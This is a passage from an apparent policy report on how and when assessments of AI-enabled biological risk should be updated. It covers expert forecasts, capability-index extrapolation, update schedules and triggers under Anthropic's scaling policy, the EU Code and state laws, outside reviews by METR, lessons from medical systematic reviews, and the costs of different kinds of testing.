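Anthropic's cases also involve trained scientists, whereas the laboratory trials tested beginners. These scientists wanted to use the models enough to disguise who and where they were. The cases do not show how much the models helped, because nobody compared the scientists' work with what they would have done without Claude, and a grant application is far from a laboratory result. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, thought they gave real-world support to concerns about covert use, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic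 says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The number of cases in such a report is a poor measure of the danger. Anthropic chose the five as examples. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If next year's report has ten cases, misuse may have increased, or Anthropic may have looked harder. A lower count would be just as hard to interpret. The platform in the first row of the table sent its riskiest questions to other companies' models, and as more users do this, Anthropic will see less misuse even if the total is growing. Companies also can't monitor how people use downloaded models.

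Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. An assessment that still cites the 2025 finding is therefore out of date, although no published trial has overturned that finding.

### What experts predicted, and when it happened

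All of these sources reveal changes after they have happened. To plan the next edition, assessors also need some idea of what changes to expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI models gained certain abilities.

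The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

Most participants did not expect models to reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore about five years too late, and an assessor who waited until the forecast date to review the evidence would be just as late.

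The survey does not show that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because the participants were answering a hypothetical question and other things have changed since, including the use of safeguards. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models were closed and protected against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if companies that make DNA had to screen their customers and orders. By late 2026 some of these protections existed, but anyone could download a model as capable as Kimi K3.

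After learning the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than the experts in biosecurity and virology. This is another reason not to rely on specialists alone, although it is only one trial. Forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

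Forecasts of when a model will pass a test can be checked within a few years. Estimates of rare disasters mostly can't. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the true annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is about 97% in the first case and 86% in the second. After ten quiet years, the reader should still put the probability of the higher figure at:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.97) ≈ 47%

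Assessors should therefore treat the 1.5% as a summary of informed opinion. The survey is more useful for its comparisons, such as which abilities worried experts most and which safeguards they thought would help.

Vaguer questions produce answers that are even harder to use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Without a definition of "meaningfully", nobody will be able to tell whether they were right.

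### Developers' own forecasts

Developers know things that outside forecasters do not, including how their unreleased models perform and what they plan to train next. The EU's Code of Practice uses this knowledge by requiring signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Signatories must define these tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would need.

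The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. It has to explain its assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is. Saying only that the next tier is "some years away" would not be enough.

These forecasts could give the EU's AI Office earlier warning than any public source. However, each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could give different dates for the same ability. Companies also have an incentive to predict late dates, which make expensive safeguards seem less urgent. If the AI Office keeps the forecasts and compares them with what happens, it will at least learn which companies tend to predict dates that are too late.

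### A simple extrapolation

Assessors without inside information can still make a rough forecast from a capability index. Suppose that a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, is 12 points above the best current model, and that the best score has been rising by 8 points a year. The threshold is then this far away:

12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 years, or 18 months

If the pace doubles to 16 points a year, the wait is halved:

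12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 years, or 9 months

For an annual assessment, this difference determines whether models reach the threshold before or after the next edition. The pace could also change partway. If it doubled after six months, models would have covered 4 of the 12 points by then and would cover the other 8 in the next six months, reaching the threshold after 12 months.

The real figures are in the same range. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. A 12-point rise would take about 10 months at the faster rate and 24 months at the slower one.

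An error in the starting score also shifts the forecast. Epoch AI's estimates for the latest models are uncertain by about 3 points either way. At 8 points a year, 3 points is 4.5 months, so a forecast of 18 months could be anywhere from 13.5 to 22.5 months.

The hardest part is deciding where on the index the threshold lies. Three of the models that worried people in 2025 score 143 (Claude Opus 4), 147 (o3) and 150 (GPT-5). This 7-point range equals six months of progress at the recent pace and more than ten months at 8 points a year. An assessor who can't say which of these scores marks the threshold should give a range of dates.

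A test on past data shows how badly the method can fail. In June 2024 the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a score of 130. At 6 points a year, a forecaster would have expected 142 in June 2026. OpenAI's o1 passed that score in December 2024, after six months instead of 24. The forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier trend that reasoning models were about to arrive.

### When the pace changes

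Signs of another change of pace appeared in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one.

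This does not mean that a capability threshold is seven times closer. The figures come from one company and one collection of text, and the faster period covers only a few months. Anthropic's chief science officer says in a response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A model can therefore become much better at helping with biology while its pretraining loss stays the same.

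Capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the difference. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, which could affect the index scores but not the loss.

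People also disagree about whether the faster pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. If so, much of the improvement is a one-off, and a forecaster who extends the new trend will predict dates that are too early. Other explanations, such as AI speeding up AI research, would make a lasting change more likely.

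The pace of progress can also change at different times at different companies. Another LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and the two speedups should not be combined into a claim that progress is now four times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

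A single date would hide this uncertainty. In the example above, assessors could write that models will probably reach the threshold in about 18 months at the current pace, but that it could take 9 months if the pace doubles or three years if it slows to 4 points a year. They should also name the index, the starting model and the threshold score so that others can repeat the calculation. For a severe risk, officials should prepare for the earliest plausible date, because safeguards take time to build and the experts in the 2025 survey erred toward complacency. Assessors can redo the calculation in a few minutes each time a model sets a new record on the index.

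## Deciding when to update

New models appear every few weeks, and most do not change an assessment's conclusions, so authors need a rule for deciding when to publish an update. They can follow a fixed schedule, such as every six months, or define triggers in advance, which are events after which they must review or update the assessment. Most current rules combine the two. With a schedule, authors check for changes even when nothing seems to have happened, and outsiders can easily see whether they kept to it. A trigger can lead to an update within weeks of an important change, but only if someone notices the change and agrees that it counts.

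### The rules in force

The *International AI Safety Report* comes out about once a year. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, with two interim updates in between. The update on capabilities came out on 15 October 2025, more than eight months after the first edition, and the update on safeguards and risk management came out only six weeks later, on 25 November. By December 2026, the second edition was ten months old and its evidence was at least a year old.

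Developers' rules are more detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company adopted voluntarily, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Two events also oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose severe risks it has already analysed in public.
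- Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The rule for internal models leaves out biological and chemical weapons, presumably because outsiders cannot use those models.

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for releasing the model. Examples include one of its stated failure conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the company is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least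 every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must review their safety framework every year, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review, and gives companies less time than California does to report most safety incidents.

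| Rule | Schedule | Triggers | Who decides that a trigger has been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | About once a year | Interim updates at the writers' discretion | The writers |
| Anthropic's policy | Every 3 to 6 months; coverage date at most 30 days before publication | A significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal model (30 days) | Anthropic |
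| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Anything that seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year; summaries on internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model; a material change to the framework (30 days); a critical safety incident (15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | The company; the state can seek fines |
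| New York's RAISE Act | Framework every year | A safety incident (72 hours) | The company; the state can seek fines |

The rules for developers mostly concern each company's own models. If a competitor releases a much stronger model, for example, Anthropic does not have to publish anything until its next Risk Report. A government or research institute that assesses the whole field therefore needs triggers that apply to every developer's models, including those that anyone can download.

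### Whether Anthropic kept to its schedule

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under this policy, both on time. The first appeared in February 2026, under a version of the policy that took effect on 24 February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second was published on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. The reports were therefore at most 171 days apart, just under six months, and the second came out 30 days after its coverage date. The next is due by 14 February 2027.

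A company can follow these rules and still leave readers with old evidence. Just before the next report is due, the evidence in the August report will be seven months old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that even the 30-day gap now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. Anthropic introduced the gap in July 2026 because it wanted its reports to be more thorough than the system cards that accompany new models, and to stay useful for several months, without having to add last-minute developments.

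Outside review adds further delay. On 8 May, METR (2026) published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the first review of the August report and came out 67 days after it. METR published another review 16 days later. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under the policy, reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but the dates on the reviews do not show when METR received this one.

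### How often to publish on a fixed schedule

The best interval between editions depends on how much work an edition takes and how quickly it loses value. Suppose an edition takes C months of one person's work to produce, and the harm from relying on it, measured in the same unit, grows steadily with age. The monthly harm is k when the edition is one month old, 2k at two months, and so on.

Authors who publish every T months spend an average of C/T a month on production. Over each cycle, the monthly loss from ageing climbs from zero to kT, so it averages kT/2. Adding these together gives:

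average monthly cost = C/T + kT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of production but increases the loss from ageing. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + k/2, is zero, which gives:

T = √(2C/k)

The values in the table are only illustrative.

| Publication | C | k | Best interval | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edition | 12 | 0.5 | About 7 months | 3.5 |
| Full edition, ageing twice as fast | 12 | 1 | About 5 months | 4.9 |
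| Short update | 1.5 | 0.5 | About 2.5 months | 1.2 |

Because of the square root, the best publishing frequency rises less than proportionally as the field speeds up. If assessments go out of date twice as fast, authors should publish about 40% more often. They should publish twice as often only if assessments go out of date four times as fast.

Nobody has measured k, so authors have to guess it, but a bad guess has a limited effect on the average cost. If the true k is four times their estimate, they will wait twice as long as they should between updates, and their average cost will be 25% above the minimum. In the first row of the table, the average cost is only about 1% above the minimum for publishing every six months, 15% for every year, and 37% for every three months. If k doubles, the average cost of a yearly schedule is 43% above the new minimum.

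The formula assumes that an assessment is fully up to date when it is published. If its evidence is already d months old, the average monthly cost rises by kd, however often the authors publish. In the first row, finishing each edition one month faster would lower that cost by 0.5, almost as much as moving from a yearly schedule to the best one. Short-staffed authors should therefore consider shortening the time between coverage and publication before promising more frequent editions.

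The last row makes short updates look better than they are, because a short update revises only part of an assessment. Suppose short updates can fix 80% of the loss from ageing, by adding things like new test scores and changes to safeguards, and the other 20% needs a full edition. Applying the formula to each part separately gives a short update about every 2.7 months and a full edition about every 15 months. The combined cost is 2.6 a month, about a quarter less than with full editions alone. If short updates can fix only half of the loss, the saving is about 4%.

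Anthropic already publishes a mix of long and short documents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is part of the company's effort to release standalone reports more often, alongside its Risk Reports and system cards.

### Why sudden jumps call for triggers

The formula also assumes that assessments lose value steadily, but capabilities sometimes jump. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached a score in six months that would have taken two years on the earlier trend. A schedule based on the average pace doesn't account for when jumps happen.

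Suppose a new model overturns an assessment's main conclusion, and relying on the old conclusion causes 4 extra units of harm a month. If editions come out every seven months and the model appears at a random time, readers wait 3.5 months on average for the next edition, which causes 14 units of harm. At worst they wait seven months, which causes 28. If a trigger leads to a short update within a month, the delay causes at most 4 units, and producing the update takes effort equivalent to another 1.5, for a total of at most 5.5.

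Authors could also reduce the delay by publishing more often. But to cut the average wait to one month, they would need a full edition every two months, which would cost 6 a month instead of 1.7.

Triggers cannot replace a schedule either, because a problem nobody has noticed cannot trigger an update. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors for eleven months, a lapse the company disclosed in its scheduled August report. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy lapses in safeguards since the previous report, so its staff have to look for them. Without a schedule, readers also can't tell whether a year without updates means nothing changed or nobody checked.

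A badly designed trigger can also miss gradual progress. Suppose authors promise to review their assessment whenever a model beats the previous best by five points on an index. Six releases could then each raise the best score by four points, 24 in total, without triggering a review. Authors can avoid this by comparing each new model with the best one they tested, rather than with the previous best.

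### How to define a trigger

A capability threshold alone is not enough to trigger an update. In Anthropic's policy, for example, one threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic defines "well-resourced" as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. It also limits the threshold to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

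This definition describes the users, the baseline and the harm, but careful people could still disagree about whether a particular model meets it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle the question. Until 2024, its policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped them because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its best tests kept changing.

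Those are reasonable concerns when a test result leads directly to expensive safeguards. A policy assessment can use much cruder tests, because its triggers only have to start a review. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2024, when it turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but did not automatically require them.

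Authors can also replace a trigger that is hard to judge with an easier one. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company could therefore decide whether a report was due by comparing two models, without settling whether either had crossed the threshold.

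A complete trigger specifies an event that outsiders can observe, what the authors must do in response, and a deadline. The invented examples below are for a public assessment of biological risk.

| Event | First response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new model scores at least 6 points higher on a named capability index than the best model the assessment tested | Run the assessment's biology tests on the new model | 30 days |
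| A model that anyone can download matches a closed model whose safeguards the assessment relied on | Revise the claims about safeguards | 30 days |
| A controlled laboratory trial finds a clear benefit for beginners | Reconsider the main conclusion | 60 days |
| A developer says that a model has met its threshold for biological weapons, or that it can no longer rule this out | Ask for the evidence and publish a short notice | 14 days |

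Some of these events happened in 2026. In July, the open model Kimi K3 overtook GPT-5, and in September, Anthropic withdrew its assurance about dangerous biological research.

### False alarms and missed changes

A sensitive trigger leads to more unnecessary updates, while an insensitive one misses more real changes. In the earlier example of a sudden jump, an average delay of 3.5 months cost 14. A short update left one month of delay, at a cost of 4, so it saved 10. The update itself cost 1.5. If p is the probability that the conclusion really has changed, an update is worthwhile when:

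10p > 1.5, or p > 15%

With these costs, a trigger is worth having even if five out of six alarms are false. But authors should not publish an update after every release. If one release in ten overturns a conclusion, as assumed earlier for illustration, each update saves 1 unit on average and costs 1.5.

The authors would do better to check each release quickly and write an update only if the check finds a problem. Suppose a check takes 0.1 months, or about two working days. If it is always accurate, it saves an average of 0.1 × (10 − 1.5) = 0.85 months, more than eight times the time it takes. If it misses a third of the real changes, it still saves about 0.57 months. Authors can also limit the number of checks by starting with the few models that set a new record on a capability index.

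Measurement error creates the same trade-off. Suppose that a threshold is 160 points on an index whose scores have a 90% margin of error of 3 points either way, about the same as Epoch AI's estimates for the latest models. If the authors set the trigger at 160, a model whose true level is exactly 160 will fail to set it off half the time. Lowering the trigger to 157 cuts that chance to 5%. But a model whose true level is only 155 will then set off the trigger about 14% of the time, compared with 0.3% before. (These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.)

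For weapons risks, the lower setting is usually better, because missing a real change could do far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary work. However, this calculation leaves out the risk that officials will stop reading urgent updates after receiving several that change nothing. Authors can reduce this risk by starting reviews readily but alerting officials only when a conclusion changes.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met

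Most developers decide for themselves whether their triggers have been met. Critics object that developers have a reason to conclude that none has been met, since meeting a threshold can bring expensive safeguards, delays and bad publicity. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, find out afterwards. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and either its leadership or the Trust decides whether the omissions are serious enough to require review.

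Developers can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these decisions can be. One way to meet it requires AI capabilities to improve, or Anthropic to expect them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to its research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the difference, and further acceleration must seem likely.

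In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, which gives combined growth of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the coverage date of the report that applied it. The revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

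According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two in the August report. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

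Outsiders had reached similar conclusions a few days earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they had, citing METR's finding that Anthropic's progress over the past year was about twice as fast as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted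 report.

If the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, Anthropic took at least 118 days to say so. The estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so nobody could have been sure whether it had been crossed. An additional trigger at 1.5 would have required Anthropic to start a public review earlier, without first settling that question. The policy suggests adding thresholds that would be reached earlier or be easier to measure, with less demanding consequences.

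Anthropic can also meet the threshold on the basis of expectations. This allows an earlier update, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk.

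One reply to the critics is that developers have to judge whether their own triggers have been met because nobody else knows enough about unreleased models. Anthropic eventually declared that it had met the threshold, and it had given METR access to private data that could have contradicted its account. Its policy also requires it to share full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and, about once a year, to pay for an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. But according to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

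Another reply is to give outsiders more power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says such evaluators have already begun work there. They could notice that a trigger had been met before the company announced it. However, an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish cannot reliably tell the public that the company has missed a trigger. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it did neither.

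For public assessments, authors can leave less to anyone's judgement. They can let an outside panel start a review, or have one start after an event that needs no interpretation, such as a new record on a named index. They can also publish a short explanation whenever they review an assessment and decide not to change it, so others can challenge the decision.

### The cost to safety staff

Developers can object that a report every six months takes safety researchers away from making models safer. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its original policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and said that the delay had allowed better testing. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, saying that the old schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead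 of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

This is good evidence against a full assessment every three months, but Anthropic's remedy was a six-month interval. If a report takes 12 months of one person's work, as in the example above, publishing it twice a year takes two full-time staff. A large developer can spare them, but a small company or a government institute with a few specialists might not be able to.

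The rules already allow researchers to save some time. Anthropic can analyse similar models together, and the EU Code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed. Regulators could save researchers more time by accepting the same document under several laws.

Outsiders also learn things from the reports that they would not otherwise know. The August report and its supporting documents ran to 186 pages, most of them new. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic reports but came to think they were worthwhile because Anthropic revealed so much that it did not have to. If the work still takes too much time from safety research, developers can shorten the scheduled reports and keep the triggers, so that staff do the most work when a model has changed the risk.

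## Revising the evidence and publishing the revision

When an update is due, the authors have to decide which conclusions to reopen and what new evidence each one needs. They can rerun an automated test in hours and get an expert team's report in weeks, but a laboratory trial takes a year or more. Most updates therefore combine new test scores with older trials with human participants, and the hardest judgement is how well the results of those trials still apply to current models.

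### Listing the affected claims

The authors begin by listing the assessment's main claims, the evidence for each and the models that researchers tested. They then mark the claims that recent events could have changed. In the invented example below, a new model has scored eight points higher on a general capability index than the best model in the assessment.

| Claim in the assessment | Could the new model change it? | What the authors do |
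|---|---|---|
| "Leading models refuse dangerous requests" | Yes | Repeat the refusal tests on the new model |
| "No model can reliably troubleshoot this procedure" | Yes | Repeat the biology tests |
| "Most beginners fail the key laboratory tasks even with a model" | Possibly | Compare the new model's advice with the old models' advice, then decide whether to commission a trial |
| "Beginners would struggle to obtain the equipment" | No | Confirm the claim and give it a new date |
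| "The overall risk is low" | Depends on the other claims | Reconsider it last |

Claims that stay the same still need a new date, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the authors checked them or forgot them.

### Finding new studies

The authors also need to find what others have published since the coverage date. Medical researchers face the same task with systematic reviews, which collect every study on a question through a documented search and, where possible, combine the results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for later findings that differed from a review's conclusions, including findings from "pivotal" trials, which they defined as trials at least three times as large as any earlier one or published in one of five leading medical journals.

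Shojania and colleagues found that the median review lasted 5.5 years before its conclusions needed to change, but important new evidence appeared within two years for 23% of reviews. Seven reviews were already out of date when they were published. These figures imply that about 12% of reviews went out of date each year. In the earlier illustration for AI, where a developer releases a model every ten weeks and one release in ten overturns a conclusion, the yearly figure was 41%. Reviews that covered more than 13 studies tended to last longer, so conclusions about AI that rest on one or two trials may go out of date sooner.

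*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed a faster method, the living review, which is an online document whose authors search for new studies continually and add them as they appear, instead of starting again every few years. Conventional reviews often came out more than a year after their last search. Elliott and colleagues expected software to help, citing work in which it cut the manual screening of titles and abstracts by up to half for new reviews and by more than 90% for updates. According to *The currency, completeness and quality of systematic reviews of acute management*, teams working on brain injury repeated their searches every three months and published the results as supplements to the original reviews. *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* reports that the World Health Organization and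 Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, have since committed to living evidence.

Cochrane's experience also shows the limits of continual updating. It had published more than 6,000 reviews by 2016 and could not keep them all current. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, describe how its policy changed from updating whenever new evidence appeared, to updating every two years, to updating according to need and priority. They recommend asking three things before an update:

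- whether the question still matters to anyone making a decision, and whether the original review was sound;
- whether there are new studies, new methods or new information about old studies;
- whether any of these would change the findings or their credibility enough to justify the work.

Credibility can justify an update even when the conclusion will stay the same. Garner and colleagues give the example of a review on treating whole communities for intestinal worms. A new trial of two million children agreed with the review's conclusions, but the review team added it because readers would not have trusted the review otherwise. Readers would also distrust an assessment of biological risk that left out the largest laboratory trial.

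Most of this transfers to AI. An institute can run a search every month, use software to screen the results and concentrate on the few questions that matter most to policy. It should search preprints, trial registers and developers' reports as well as journals, because a typical journal article covers models that are well over a year old. Trial registers can also give early warning of new results. Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before the participants started in June 2025, almost eight months before they published the results. Where registrations are public, an institute can schedule an update around a result it knows is coming.

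The medical method works less well for combining the results of uplift trials. Doctors may test the same drug for decades, so each trial adds to what they know about one treatment. If five equally large trials measure the same effect, combining them shrinks the margin of error to about 45% (1/√5) of the margin for one trial. Uplift trials of successive models measure different effects, so if models are improving, the average result will understate how much the newest one helps.

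Garner and colleagues also advise against updating a review once something better has replaced the treatment it covers. For example, dentists are using amalgam less, so Garner and colleagues expect nobody to update a review of amalgam fillings. If authors of AI assessments followed this advice literally, they would stop updating almost all of them within months. But officials still need to know whether AI helps beginners, whichever model is current, so authors should keep the question open and treat each major model as a new treatment.

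Some evidence accumulates from one trial to the next. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet group showed how well beginners do without AI, which METR says had been a major point of disagreement. Later researchers can compare their results with this baseline if they recruit similar people and set the same tasks.

Frequent updating also raises the risk of a false alarm, because authors have another chance of one each time they test the growing body of evidence for a significant effect. With a 5% significance level and five tests at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Elliott and colleagues discuss stricter rules for repeated testing, and suggest Bayesian methods as an alternative. These start with a probability and adjust it as evidence arrives, so authors don't have to declare a result significant or not at every update.

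### What each kind of test costs

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The median time per task ranged from 5 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 35 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5, so a full run takes roughly 2 to 12 hours if the agent does one task at a time. The comparison of models' answers on bede.im cost $4.59 in fees and each answer took between 3 and 27 minutes, but an expert still had to grade the answers.

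Short tests give imprecise results. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria in LabBench, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. If two models' scores are independent, a gap between them of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Running each model several times and comparing the models task by task can reduce this imprecision.

Building a new test costs far more than rerunning an existing one. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to the similarly named LabBench, cost $2.9 million. It adds that models beat most such tests within months, which raises the tests' cost per year of use.

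Expert testing takes longer because people have to question the model and judge its answers. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report. At an assumed $1,500 a day each, four specialists working full time for those three weeks would cost $90,000. Studies with many participants need many more expert hours. For the Amazon study of attack plans, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and recruited 67 experts to grade their work. The participants wrote about 700 plans, and experts graded each one four to six times, for a total of at least 2,800 gradings. If each grading took an hour, one person working full time would have needed about a year and a half to do them all. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could grade plans first and experts could check the scores, but only after this approach has been carefully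 compared with fully human grading.

Laboratory trials are the slowest evidence to produce. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that they are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

| Method | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question put to several models | bede.im | 3 to 27 minutes per answer | $4.59 in fees, plus an expert's time |
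| Rerun of an automated test | Reilly and colleagues | About 2 to 12 hours per model | Fees for using the model |
| New automated test | Virology Capabilities Test; LAB-Bench | Months (rough estimate) | $0.4 million; $2.9 million |
| Expert testing | SecureBio | 18 days | About $90,000 (illustrative) |
| Planning study graded by experts | Gupta and colleagues | Months (rough estimate) | At least 2,800 expert gradings |
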